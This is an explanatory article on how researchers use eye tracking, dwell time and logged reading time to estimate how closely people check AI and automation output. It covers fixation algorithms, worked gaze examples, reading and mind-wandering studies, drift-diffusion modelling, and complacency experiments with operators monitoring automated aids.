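# Eye tracking and dwell time as measures of how closely people check AI output

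## What gaze and reading-time measures record

Eye tracking records where a person's eyes point and how they move over time. Psychologists have recorded eye movements since the early 1900s, and researchers now also use them to estimate how closely people check AI output, such as a reading of a medical image, a block of code or an answer to a question. Researchers often measure dwell time, the time a person's gaze spends inside a chosen part of the screen. Reading time is a cheaper substitute that needs no camera, only a clock that starts when the output appears and stops when the person responds. Both measures are indirect, because checking happens in thought and researchers have to infer it from behaviour.

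Suppose a student asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed. The answer, on the left of the screen, gives 1987, as does the source passage on the right. The student looks at the screen for a little over two seconds and clicks "Accept". The click doesn't show whether the student checked the answer, because the answer is right and a careless reader would have accepted it too. A researcher's only other evidence is the record of where the student looked and for how long.

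### From camera images to fixations

Most modern studies use a video-based tracker, in which one or more cameras film the eye while an infrared lamp lights it. In the usual arrangement, which *RELAY* describes, software finds the centre of the pupil and the lamp's bright reflection on the cornea in each image. These two points shift relative to each other as the eye turns. The software converts them into a position on the screen using a formula fitted to the individual eye. Fitting the formula is called calibration. In the most common procedure, according to *Eye tracker calibration*, the person looks at a series of markers at known positions.

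An eye tracker records a long list of samples, each with a time, a horizontal position and a vertical position. At 60 hertz, it records a sample about every 17 milliseconds (ms). Each position may be off by about a degree of visual angle, which is the angle that a distance on the screen spans at the eye. Before researchers analyse checking, software sorts the samples into fixations and saccades. A fixation is a period, usually a few tenths of a second, in which the eye stays nearly still and takes in detail. A saccade is the fast jump from one fixation to the next.

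Gaze samples can be sorted into fixations and saccades by speed. The velocity-threshold algorithm described in *eSEE-d* computes the speed of the eye between successive samples and labels those below a chosen speed as fixation and the rest as saccade. It then joins neighbouring fixation samples into one fixation, located at their average position. A further rule discards fixations that are too short. At 60 samples per second, a threshold of 30° per second corresponds to a movement of half a degree between samples.

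The other classic method goes by spread. The dispersion-threshold algorithm takes a window of consecutive samples and computes

D = [max(x) − min(x)] + [max(y) − min(y)],

where x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions. If the samples in the window range from 10.0° to 10.3° horizontally and from 5.0° to 5.2° vertically, D is 0.5°. The window starts at the shortest duration that the researcher will accept as a fixation. When D exceeds the threshold, the window moves on by one sample. When D is below it, the window grows until the next sample would push D over the limit, and the software registers everything inside as one fixation. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* gives 0.5° to 1° as the usual spread and 100 to 200 ms as the usual minimum duration.

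The thresholds that separate one kind of eye movement from another are conventions. Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2025) found no theoretical consensus on them in *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*. They also report how well the algorithms agree with human coders, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The velocity method typically reaches 0.65 to 0.75 for still images, and the dispersion method rarely passes 0.45. Human experts are not a fixed standard either. Hessels, Niehorster and colleagues (2018) surveyed 124 eye-movement researchers for *Is the eye-movement field confused about fixations and saccades?* and got a variety of definitions of fixations and saccades. The differences did not seem to follow the researchers' background or experience.

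Settings vary between studies. The speed limit in *eSEE-d* is 45° per second, with a minimum fixation of 55 ms. *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference* (Cho and Lim, 2026), an experiment on people reading AI answers beside their sources, used 30° per second and 60 ms. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), which tracked software engineers reviewing code, defines a fixation as a stop of more than 200 ms. These choices affect the number of fixations more than their total time. If one filter joins two neighbouring fixations that another keeps apart, the count drops from two to one while the total time hardly changes. Fixation counts from different studies are therefore barely comparable unless the filters match.

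### One gaze record worked through

To turn fixations into measures, the researcher marks regions of the screen, called areas of interest, and software adds up the fixations in each. The treaty example has two that matter, the answer and the source. The invented records below show two students looking at that screen, with times in milliseconds from when it appeared. Both students clicked "Accept" at 2,300 ms.

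| Fixation | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer, 0–220 | Answer, 0–240 |
| 2 | Answer, 250–490 | Answer, 270–510 |
| 3 | Answer, 520–710 | Source, 560–810 |
| 4 | Answer, 740–1,000 | Answer, 860–1,110 |
| 5 | Source, 1,050–1,260 | Source, 1,160–1,410 |
| 6 | Source, 1,290–1,540 | Answer, 1,460–1,700 |
| 7 | Source, 1,570–1,800 | Source, 1,750–2,000 |
| 8 | Button, 1,850–2,300 | Button, 2,050–2,300 |

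The gaps are saccades. In this example, each saccade within the answer or within the source covers 2°, each saccade between the two covers 12°, and the last one, to the button, covers 8°. The standard measures then have the following values, which refer to the source unless the definition states otherwise.

| Measure | Definition | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | Number of fixations in the area | 3 | 3 |
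| Total fixation duration | Sum of the durations of those fixations | 690 ms | 750 ms |
| Mean fixation duration | Total fixation duration divided by fixation count | 230 ms | 250 ms |
| Dwell time | All time that gaze spends inside the area, including saccades within it | 750 ms | 750 ms |
| Time to first fixation | Time from display to the start of the first fixation in the area | 1,050 ms | 560 ms |
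| Revisits | Returns to the area after the first visit | 0 | 2 |
| Gaze transitions | Moves of gaze between answer and source, in either direction | 1 | 5 |
| Mean saccade length | Average distance between successive fixations, whole screen | 4.3° | 10.0° |
| Logged reading time | Time from display to response, as recorded by software | 2,300 ms | 2,300 ms |

Both students had the same dwell times, 750 ms on the source and 1,000 ms on the answer. Their fixation counts and total time also matched. But Reader A went through the answer once and the source once, while Reader B moved between them five times, as one would expect of someone checking a claim against its evidence. A study that reported only dwell time would miss this difference.

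Real readers can also spend similar total time on sources in two layouts but look at them a different number of times. Cho and Lim recorded the gaze of 23 students, who saw each of four screens for a minute. Total fixation duration on the sources averaged 9.1 seconds when they were on cards above the answer and 10.8 seconds when they were in a side panel, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. But the students' gaze entered the cards 10.0 times on average and the panel 4.3 times.

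Several of these definitions are less settled than the table suggests. Looking time, dwell time, total fixation time and glance duration all describe time spent in an area, but Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that their definitions can differ substantially. Under the international standard for driving research, for instance, a glance also includes the saccade that brings the eye into the area. Applying that rule to the same recordings breaks the tie between the two students. Reader A's single entry adds 50 ms, for a total of 800 ms, and Reader B's three entries add 150 ms, for a total of 900 ms.

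Researchers also need rules for counting visits and transitions. In *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, a visit to an object lasts until the eye fixates a new object or lands far from the old one, and a later return counts as a new visit. *Agent-Object Relationships in Level-2 Visual Perspective Taking* counts a move from one area to another as a transition only if the eye fixates nothing else on the way. If Reader B had stopped at the button between the answer and the source, that move would not have counted. When a screen has many areas, researchers often use a transition matrix, a table of how often gaze went from each area to each other area.

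Saccade length can be a misleading measure of thoroughness when a reader checks an answer against a source, because comparing distant passages requires long saccades. Khojah and colleagues use it as a proxy for thoroughness, reasoning that short saccades go with detailed inspection and long ones with broad scanning and possible skipping. That is plausible within a single block of code. By this measure, Reader B, at 10.0°, looks like the more careless of the two students, but the figure is 2° for both when only saccades within areas are counted.

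Logged reading time is the least precise of the measures because the software doesn't record where the eyes were. A third student who glanced at a phone for two seconds and then clicked would also score 2,300 ms. Even when a person never looks away, they aren't taking in text for some of the logged time. In Cho and Lim's experiment, fixations took up only about 47 seconds of each 60-second display, and saccades, blinks and lost tracking made up the rest. Researchers without an eye tracker sometimes add cursor or scrolling records to partly make up for the missing gaze data.

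Most trackers also estimate pupil size. The pupil tends to widen with mental effort, so its size can serve as a rough measure of how hard a person is working. But the pupil also responds to light, and its size doesn't show what the work is for.

### From display to detection

A student can have a source open without checking it. Similarly, an AI output can be on the screen without the person looking at it, and the person can look at it without understanding it, comparing it with evidence, or detecting that it is wrong. Scrutiny is examination that could reveal an error. It requires at least understanding the output, and usually comparing it with a source on the screen or with what the person already knows. Scrutiny does not always lead to detection, which is noticing that the output is wrong.

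A software log records whether an output was on the screen and for how long, and a person cannot have spent longer reading it than it was displayed. This upper limit can be enough to rule out a full reading without eye tracking. Someone who responds after two seconds could have read a one-line answer and a one-line source, but could not have read a five-hundred-word source in full.

Eye tracking is best at showing whether a person looked at something. Fixation count, total fixation duration and dwell time all help show this, and time to first fixation shows how soon the person began looking. When checking an answer requires several pieces of information, researchers can also compute verification completeness, the share of those pieces that the person opened or looked at. A student who looks at three of the four passages needed to check an answer scores 75 percent.

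Gaze data is better evidence that someone did not read something than that they did. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, point out that a tracker can establish where an observer looked but not what the observer saw. In visual search experiments, people sometimes fixate the target they are looking for, carry on searching, and come back to it later. But if a person never looked anywhere near an item, and it was too far from every fixation to be legible, we can confidently say that the person did not take it in. So a student with no fixations on or near the source did not check the answer against it during the recording, while three fixations on the source would not establish whether the student had checked.

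None of the area totals measures understanding, but word-by-word measures come closer. Reading researchers use first fixation duration (the length of the first fixation on a word), gaze duration (the sum of all fixations on the word before the eye first leaves it) and regressions (saccades back to earlier text). In ordinary reading, people look longer at rare words than at common ones, a sign that they are processing the words. In their 2025 tutorial, Hooge and colleagues describe an experiment by Reichle and colleagues in which four people read an entire novel on a screen and reported when their minds had wandered. Just before those reports, their fixations were longer than usual but no longer differed between rare and common words, which suggests that they were taking in less of the text.

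Four readers is a very small sample, though a later experiment with single sentences also found no effect of word frequency during mind-wandering. Schad and colleagues, whose work the same tutorial covers, planted errors in stories and used missed errors, rather than self-reports, to identify mindless reading. Before a missed error, fixations were not longer than normal, and the effect of word frequency on long words was weaker but still present. Mean fixation duration is therefore a poor measure of understanding, since inattention lengthened it in one experiment but not in another. A comprehension question after the task would be a better measure.

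Gaze transitions and revisits are the closest eye tracking comes to measuring whether a reader compared a claim with its evidence, but they can understate or overstate how much comparing took place. Reader A could have remembered the year 1987 from the answer and matched it in the source, which would take only one transition. Reader B could have gone back and forth because the passage was confusing. Cho and Lim argue that much of the long looking in their own data probably reflects a similar difficulty, that of working out which source belonged to which sentence. They divide verification into noticing a source, attending to it, mapping a claim onto the evidence that supports it, and acting on the result, and they state that their gaze measures cover only noticing and attending. For a longer answer, it would be more informative to treat each claim and its supporting passage as a pair of small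 areas and count whether gaze moved between the two.

No gaze measure shows whether a person has detected an error. Measuring detection requires an output that the researcher knows to be wrong and a response that the researcher can score. In the treaty example, the researcher could change the year in the answer to 1978, leave the source unchanged, and see which students object. Asking them what is wrong is better still, because a student may reject the answer for an unrelated reason. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) prepared a correct and an incorrect version of the AI's advice for every factual claim, and scored each participant's true-or-false judgment alongside the eye data. Their gaze measures were fixation counts and durations, saccade counts and lengths, and time to first fixation, with no count of moves between the advice and the evidence. Khojah and colleagues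 planted faults in the code that their 32 engineers reviewed, but chose not to score whether anyone found them. Their recordings can show whether the engineers looked longer at a piece of code, but not whether they found a fault when they did.

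## Why looking should predict catching errors, and what can break the link

The idea that looking time reflects mental work comes from research on reading. In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed two assumptions. The immediacy assumption is that readers try to interpret each word as soon as they reach it, and the eye-mind assumption is that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. If both are true, a reader whose eye rests on a word for 400 ms has spent 400 ms processing it. A reader comparing an AI answer with its source should then look longer at a wrong year, and a reader who doesn't look at the year should miss the error.

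### Evidence from reading

Just and Carpenter's laboratory recorded where readers fixated and for how long. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, used the recordings to constrain computer models of comprehension. The best-known evidence for the link is the extra time readers spend on rare words. *Do your eyes give you away?* (Steindorf and Rummel, 2019) gives the example of "vat", which takes longer to identify than "cat". Both words have three letters, so length can't explain the difference.

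Time spent looking at the end of a sentence is weaker evidence. Readers often pause there, and researchers usually take the pause as a sign that readers are combining the words into a meaning. But Schad, Nuthmann and Engbert (2012), in *Your mind wanders weakly, your mind wanders deeply*, found no reliable overall pause after accounting for word length and frequency. This matters for checking because a reader can recognise every word of a false claim without working out what it asserts.

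Later models still link difficulty to looking, but more loosely. *EMTeC* (2024), a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading machine-generated text, describes two. In the E-Z Reader model, a word's frequency and predictability affect how long the eye stays on it and whether the reader skips it. In the SWIFT model, a random timer starts each eye movement, and a hard word delays the timer. A single long fixation may therefore be due to chance, so researchers need to average over many words.

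Attention can also move without the eyes. Readers often identify the next word while still looking at the current one, and then skip it. So if the eye landed close to a short word such as "not", the lack of a fixation on the word itself is poor evidence that the reader overlooked it.

All this evidence concerns reading. According to *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements*, researchers have done very little to test whether the assumptions of reading models hold for other tasks. Someone checking a scan or a control panel may use their eyes differently, and operators and radiologists sometimes look straight at the decisive information and miss it.

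### Reading without attending

The eyes can also keep moving over a text while the reader thinks about something else. *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading* (Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler, 2010) reports the experiment with four novel readers mentioned earlier. Each student read Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions and pressed a key whenever they caught their mind wandering, which happened 8 to 36 times per student. Every two to four minutes they also answered a computer prompt about whether they had been "zoning out". On average they answered yes to 9% of these prompts, so they had been drifting without noticing it. They still got 81% of the four-choice comprehension questions right.

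Fixations were longer before lapses that the students caught themselves, in every window from the last 10 seconds to the last two minutes. The lack of response to rare words in the last few seconds is less certain, because the researchers had much less data from lapses than from normal reading, which makes an effect harder to find. Over the two minutes before a lapse caught by a prompt, word frequency affected gaze duration at least as much as usual, with a drop of 5.2 ms for each unit of log frequency, compared with 4.0 ms in normal reading. The students may have drifted in and out of attention during those two minutes.

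Later experiments conflict on whether mind wandering makes people look at text for longer. Steindorf and Rummel compared five studies, including the one with the Austen readers, and found contradictions even on simple measures. Readers made fewer fixations during mind wandering in a study of 12 people and more in a study of 26. In their own larger experiment, Steindorf and Rummel analysed data from 107 people who read two chapters by Oliver Sacks and were asked about their thoughts after each of the same ten sentences. Readers whose minds had wandered took 9.9 seconds over a sentence, against 9.5 seconds for those on task. The difference was statistically reliable, but reading times had a standard deviation of more than three seconds, so one can tell almost nothing from a single time about whether the reader was paying attention. By contrast, Franklin, Schooler and Smallwood (2011) had people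 press a key to bring up each word and found that they sped up when their minds wandered.

*Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) pooled 16 datasets and found no reliable difference between mind wandering and attentive reading in any measure of time. The average difference in gaze duration, which eight datasets reported, was almost exactly zero. Only three datasets were available for the total time spent on a passage, and they leaned towards slower reading during mind wandering. People did skip more words and make fewer fixations on each word when their minds wandered.

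The result for fixations per word is weaker than it looks. It comes from four datasets. In two of them, expert raters identified mind wandering by inspecting plots of the eye movements, which makes the finding partly circular. In a third, from Schad and colleagues, this measure included rereading after the reader had reached an error.

Schad and colleagues' experiment comes closest of these to testing how people check text. Thirty students aged 17 to 20 read 50 school stories, pressing a key whenever the text stopped making sense. Each student saw 48 planted errors, from nonsense words to sentences that contradicted the ones around them, and missed about 40% of them. They caught nonsense words more readily than errors they could find only by following the meaning.

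In the first half of the experiment, the students paused for less time at the ends of sentences before an error they went on to miss, while their response to rare words stayed normal. They were apparently still recognising words but no longer combining their meanings. A false statement in a fluent AI answer is an error of meaning, so evidence that someone processed the words does not show that they could have caught it.

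The researchers also tried to predict from a single gaze whether a student would miss a nonsense word about 13 words later. They used data from the second half of the experiment, in which students missed 44% of all errors. The table gives the estimated chance of a miss after a gaze on a word of at least ten letters.

| Gaze on the earlier word | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 ms | 60% | 42% |
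| 500 ms or more | 33% | 63% |

Looking time was informative only relative to how much attention the text required, because a long look was a good sign on a rare word but a bad sign on a common one.

### Four causes of a correlation

If a study finds that people who looked longer at AI answers caught more of the errors, or fewer, at least four processes could have produced the result. These processes have different implications for whether making people slow down would improve their checking.

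| Process | Correlation between looking time and detection | Effect on detection of making people look longer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking longer uncovers the error | Positive | Rises |
| Noticing a problem prompts longer looking | Positive | None |
| A difficult item takes longer and hides its error better | Negative | None |
| A skilled person needs less time and catches more | Negative | None |

The last column describes each process as if it acted alone. In practice they act together, so a correlation near zero may mean that two of them have cancelled each other out.

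Looking must cause detection to some extent, since nobody can catch an error in text they never took in, but it is often not enough. In *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018) showed people sentences in which the word "the" appeared twice in a row, then asked whether there had been an error. Readers noticed the repetition on 46% of trials. When they had fixated both copies, they noticed it on 66%, so they still missed about a third of the repetitions they had looked at directly. Some of the increase may have occurred because readers noticed something odd first and then looked back at the second copy.

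There is strong evidence that readers look longer at errors they notice. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, reviewed experiments from their own laboratory and concluded that when readers fail to notice an error, their eye movements generally show no sign that they registered it. *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness* (2008) reports the same for words that don't fit the meaning of a sentence, with eye movements changing only when the reader also reported the anomaly. Staub, Wolf and Dillon, in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, extend the finding to singular subjects with plural verbs.

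An error slows readers down only if they notice it. In a study that records total time on each answer, detected errors will therefore tend to have longer times, even if every reader was equally careful up to the moment of noticing. Suppose two people each read an answer for five seconds. One sees nothing wrong and accepts it. The other spots a wrong year, rereads the source for six seconds and rejects the answer. Their totals are 5 and 11 seconds, but the extra six seconds came after the discovery and can't have caused it.

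Schad and colleagues' data may contain an example of this. They compared nine overall measures between errors that readers caught and errors they missed. Eight counted only eye movements made before the reader reached the error, and none of these differed reliably. The ninth, the number of times readers went over a word, also counted looking back afterwards. Only this measure differed, with readers making more passes when they had caught the error.

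Difficulty makes people look longer but catch fewer errors. A claim that depends on three passages of a technical source takes longer to check than a date, and an error in it is easier to miss. If a study mixes the two kinds of claim, people will look longer at the items where they do worst.

Skill has a similar effect across people. *Eye fixations predict reading comprehension* (1990) compared highly skilled and less skilled student readers and reports that the duration of their fixations predicted comprehension. Skilled readers generally make shorter fixations. An expert who needs four seconds to see that a line of code is wrong may therefore seem less thorough than a beginner who stares at it for thirty seconds and gives up.

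### Why slow answers can be less accurate

The drift-diffusion model is a standard model in psychology of how decision time and accuracy are connected. It is an evidence-accumulation model, in which a person samples evidence gradually until it reaches a boundary and then decides (Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth, 2026, *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*). In this model, someone judging a wrong answer from an AI keeps a running tally that moves up with each sign that the answer is wrong and down with each sign that it is right. They reject the answer if the tally reaches the upper boundary and accept it if the tally reaches the lower one.

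The tally has an average speed towards the correct boundary, the drift rate v, which is high when the evidence is clear. It also jitters at random, and this is why people sometimes reach the wrong boundary. If the tally starts at zero, the boundaries lie at a distance b on either side, and the noise has unit strength, then

chance of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−2vb))

average decision time = (b / v) × (1 − e^(−2vb)) / (1 + e^(−2vb)).

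*Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat* illustrates the basic model with v = 0.7 and b = 1, which gives 80% correct decisions. The other two rows below follow from the formulas. Time is in the model's own units.

| Situation | Drift rate v | Boundary b | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer evidence | 0.7 | 1 | 80% | 0.86 |
| Weaker evidence | 0.35 | 1 | 67% | 0.96 |
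| Weaker evidence, more caution | 0.35 | 2 | 80% | 3.45 |

Halving the strength of the evidence makes decisions slower and less accurate. Moving the boundaries apart, so that the person needs more evidence before deciding, makes decisions slower but more accurate. Longer times can therefore go with lower accuracy when the evidence varies from item to item, and with higher accuracy when the level of caution varies. A single recorded time does not show whether weak evidence or greater caution lengthened it.

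The model also explains why errors can be slow even when a person's caution never changes. When all the items are of one kind and the tally starts midway, correct and incorrect decisions take the same time on average. But if half the items have the clearer evidence and half the weaker, about 63% of the mistakes come from the weaker half, which also takes longer to decide, so mistakes are slower on average. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes this variation in drift rate as one way for the model to produce slow errors.

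Fast errors arise when the starting point varies, because the tally sometimes begins so close to the wrong boundary that a little noise can carry it across. Someone who trusts an AI system might start near "accept" and miss its errors quickly. Missed errors can take less or more time than caught ones, depending on which kind of variation dominates.

Researchers usually fit the model to simple choices between two responses, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Checking a long answer involves searching for evidence as well as weighing it, so the numbers above are not estimates of how long real checks take.

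### A correlation that points the wrong way

To see the effect of difficulty, suppose a study collects 400 trials, each with an error in the AI's answer. Half the errors are easy, and people spend an average of 8 seconds on each and catch 90% of them. The other half are hard, and people spend an average of 20 seconds on each and catch 40%. Within each type, half the trials are quicker than average and half are slower, and people catch more of the errors in the slower ones.

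| Type of error | Time per trial | Trials | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 s | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| Easy | 10 s | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Hard | 16 s | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Hard | 24 s | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Four extra seconds are associated with ten more catches per hundred trials among the easy errors, and eight extra seconds with twenty more among the hard errors. In both cases, the detection rate is higher by an average of 2.5 percentage points per extra second. The correlation between time and detection is +0.17 for the easy errors and +0.20 for the hard ones.

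If the researcher ignores the type of error and pools all 400 trials, the correlation becomes −0.39, and a straight line through the data falls by 2.7 points per second. The researcher might conclude that long inspection is useless or even harmful, although more time went with better detection for every type of error.

The covariance, which determines the sign of a correlation, shows where the reversal comes from. It splits into a part within types and a part between them:

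total covariance = average covariance within types + covariance of the type averages.

The average covariance between time and detection within each type is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = +0.25. Hard errors get 6 seconds more than the overall mean of 14 seconds, and their detection rate is 25 points below the overall 65%. Easy errors differ from the overall figures by the same amounts in the opposite direction, so the covariance between types is 6 × (−0.25) = −1.5. The total is −1.25, because the difference between easy and hard errors has six times the effect of the benefit from extra time.

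Differences between people can cause the same reversal. If the quick trials came mostly from experts and the slow ones from beginners, the pooled correlation could be negative even though each person did better when they took longer.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether looking predicts detection needs correct outputs as well as ones the researcher knows to be wrong, because otherwise a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Schad and colleagues varied which version of a passage each student saw, so the same part of the story could contain an error for one student but not for another. Students objected to 7% of the error-free passages in the first half of the experiment and 3% in the second. The researchers used signal detection theory, which combines the rates of correct and false objections, to measure students' ability to tell errors from sound text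 separately from their general readiness to object.

Instructions also affect how many errors people catch. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, participants' detection rate for misspellings was about 10 percentage points lower when they were told to read for information than when the instructions emphasised finding errors. If participants are told to look for mistakes, a study may therefore overstate how many they would catch in ordinary use.

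The researcher must also count only the gaze that came before the person noticed the error. People press the key some time after they notice, so the last part of the record before the press may include gaze from after that moment. Adding up all the gaze before noticing would also make successful checkers look less thorough, because someone who notices at five seconds has at most five seconds of earlier gaze, while someone who never notices may have twenty. One solution is to compare people over the same opening period, say the first four seconds, leaving out anyone who noticed the error during it. Another is to test, second by second, whether people who have looked more so far are more likely to notice the error in the next second.

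Schad and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing the words before the error. This can show whether a reader was paying attention, but not whether they inspected the error itself. They also discarded trials in which the student fixated fewer than half the words of the error sentence, to separate mindless reading from skimming. A study of how people check AI output would need to keep those trials, since skimming is one of the main behaviours such a study is meant to detect.

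To account for skill and difficulty, researchers should test whether a person catches more errors when they look longer than they usually do, given how hard people generally find the item. Steindorf and Rummel's design partly does this. All their readers saw the same ten sentences, and the statistical model gave each reader and each sentence a separate baseline. It also adjusted for time since the start, because minds wander more as a session goes on. Separate baselines don't fully isolate the comparison within a person, so researchers should also subtract each person's average looking time from their time on each item. This keeps being a slow reader in general from counting as looking longer.

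Even this comparison can't establish that looking longer helps people catch errors, because a person who is more alert on some trials may both look longer and catch more errors on those trials. Only an experiment that changes how long people look can rule out that explanation.

Finally, a prediction from gaze has to be more accurate than a guess made without it. Schad and colleagues' best predictions were correct 68.3% of the time, which they compared with random guessing. A stricter comparison would be with always guessing that the student noticed the error, since students noticed 56% of all errors in that half of the experiment.

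In the worked example, people catch 65% of the errors, so someone who always predicts "caught" is right 65% of the time. Predicting "caught" for easy errors and "missed" for hard ones is right 75% of the time, without any gaze data. Adding looking times to the type of error leaves accuracy at 75%. The times do carry information, but they never make a miss more likely than a catch on an easy error, or a catch more likely than a miss on a hard one, so the predictions stay the same.

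The AUC is a better score for this purpose. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen caught error above a randomly chosen missed one, and guessing scores 0.5. Looking time alone scores 0.27 on the pooled trials, worse than guessing, because people look longest at the hard errors, which they miss more often. The type of error alone scores 0.775, and adding looking time raises this to 0.816. Looking time therefore adds about 0.04 for a researcher who already knows how hard each error is.

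## Experiments on operators monitoring automation

Psychologists have studied how people check automation in simulated cockpits, control rooms and self-driving cars. The participant operates an automated system that runs a process or diagnoses faults in it, and has to catch the system's failures. The researcher decides when the system fails, and so knows the correct answer for each failure.

Many of these studies try to measure complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than a stated standard requires. Automation bias is the related tendency to rely on automated advice instead of looking thoroughly at the available information. It can lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey describe the two as overlapping phenomena in which attention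 plays a central role. To measure either, researchers must first decide how much checking is enough.

### How much looking is enough

In the 1960s, John Senders, a pioneer of research on how people watch instruments, proposed a standard for how often to look at a dial. Eisma (2021) explains in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* that the standard is based on the sampling theorem from signal processing. A pointer's movement combines slow and fast swings. If the fastest swing repeats W times a second, someone who looks at the pointer at least 2W times a second can reconstruct the whole movement. W is the dial's bandwidth, so a dial with a bandwidth of 0.5 hertz needs one look a second. A viewer who can read the pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks, or W a second.

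Senders tested this on small groups of five people. With four dials, they looked more often at the faster ones, at close to the rate that the theory required. With six dials they still favoured the faster ones, but much less strongly, and their behaviour followed the line

glances per second = 0.18 + 0.61W.

The table compares this line with both versions of the standard.

| Bandwidth of dial (hertz) | Looks needed per second, position only (2W) | Looks needed per second, position and speed (W) | Looks per second by Senders's viewers |
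|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| All six | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.81 |

Viewers looked at the fastest dial half as often as they should have if they can read only the pointer's position, but almost exactly often enough if they can also read its speed. Whether the same gaze data show complacent or adequate monitoring therefore depends on what we assume people take in at a glance.

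Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. The students watched seven 90-second videos and pressed the spacebar whenever a pointer crossed a marked threshold. Their glance rates closely matched those of Senders's viewers. Eisma and colleagues could also link eye movements to the position of each pointer at each moment, which Senders's equipment did not allow. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45° away. So they were responding to what the pointers were doing rather than looking on a fixed schedule. A standard that depends only on bandwidth leaves out this response, along with the other influences in the SEEV model, which predicts where people look from salience, effort, expectancy and value.

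The students pressed the key in time for about half the crossings, from 48% in the first video they watched to 51% in the last. They had no automated aid and no other task, so complacency about automation can't explain the crossings they missed.

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed failures don't establish complacency unless the researcher knows the best possible rate of looking and can show that the operator looked less often than that. Someone watching several displays must look away from each of them at times, and a failure can begin and end before they look back. Suppose the best schedule means checking a gauge once every 10 seconds, and a failure stays visible for 4 seconds. An operator who followed the schedule perfectly would catch only 40% of the failures and miss the rest.

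In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson worked out the best schedule for dividing attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model assigns a penalty to each possible schedule, and the schedule with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. Growing complacency would be expected to make them less efficient. This conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, since a higher penalty for a missed failure may lead to a different schedule.

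### Checking a diagnosis by clicking

When an automated aid diagnoses a fault, researchers can use a more concrete standard, a list of the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, drew up such lists for AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. When the oxygen or nitrogen supply developed a fault, an alarm came on and an automated aid proposed a diagnosis. The participant had to identify the cause and order the right repair. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs that could confirm or contradict the aid's diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on them, and each then remained visible for 10 seconds.

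Most diagnoses took two to four readings to confirm. The most complex faults took two readings and two test interventions in the system. The software logged every click, but the researchers did not use an eye tracker in this experiment or their follow-up.

The first experiment had 56 engineering students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of it. The first version only diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third did both and carried out the actions once the student confirmed them. All the students trained for a day beforehand, and the researchers told those with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. They also had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking competed with other work. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over three 40-minute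 blocks, then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault wasn't especially hard to identify, as 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right. Eleven of the 18 who followed the aid had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had missed at least one. How completely students checked did not differ reliably between those who made the error and those who avoided it.

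Total time was also a poor guide to whether students would follow a wrong diagnosis. While the aid was available, students whose aid also carried out the repair took an average of 20.9 seconds to send the correct repair order, compared with about 28 seconds in the other two groups. They saved some of this time by skipping test interventions on the most complex faults. Five of the 14 students in the faster group followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the slower groups. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

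The design of the aid can also change how long people spend checking it. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, with essentially the same task, the most automated aid acted on its own after a fixed interval unless vetoed, so participants had nothing to gain by confirming quickly. People with this aid spent more time cross-checking than people with a less automated one. Verification times from two systems are therefore hard to compare if one lets the operator move on sooner.

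### Long looks before or after noticing

The time students spent on each reading they opened did separate those who caught the error from those who missed it. The two groups did not differ when the aid was right. On the faulty trial, the students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had before, while the others kept to their usual pace.

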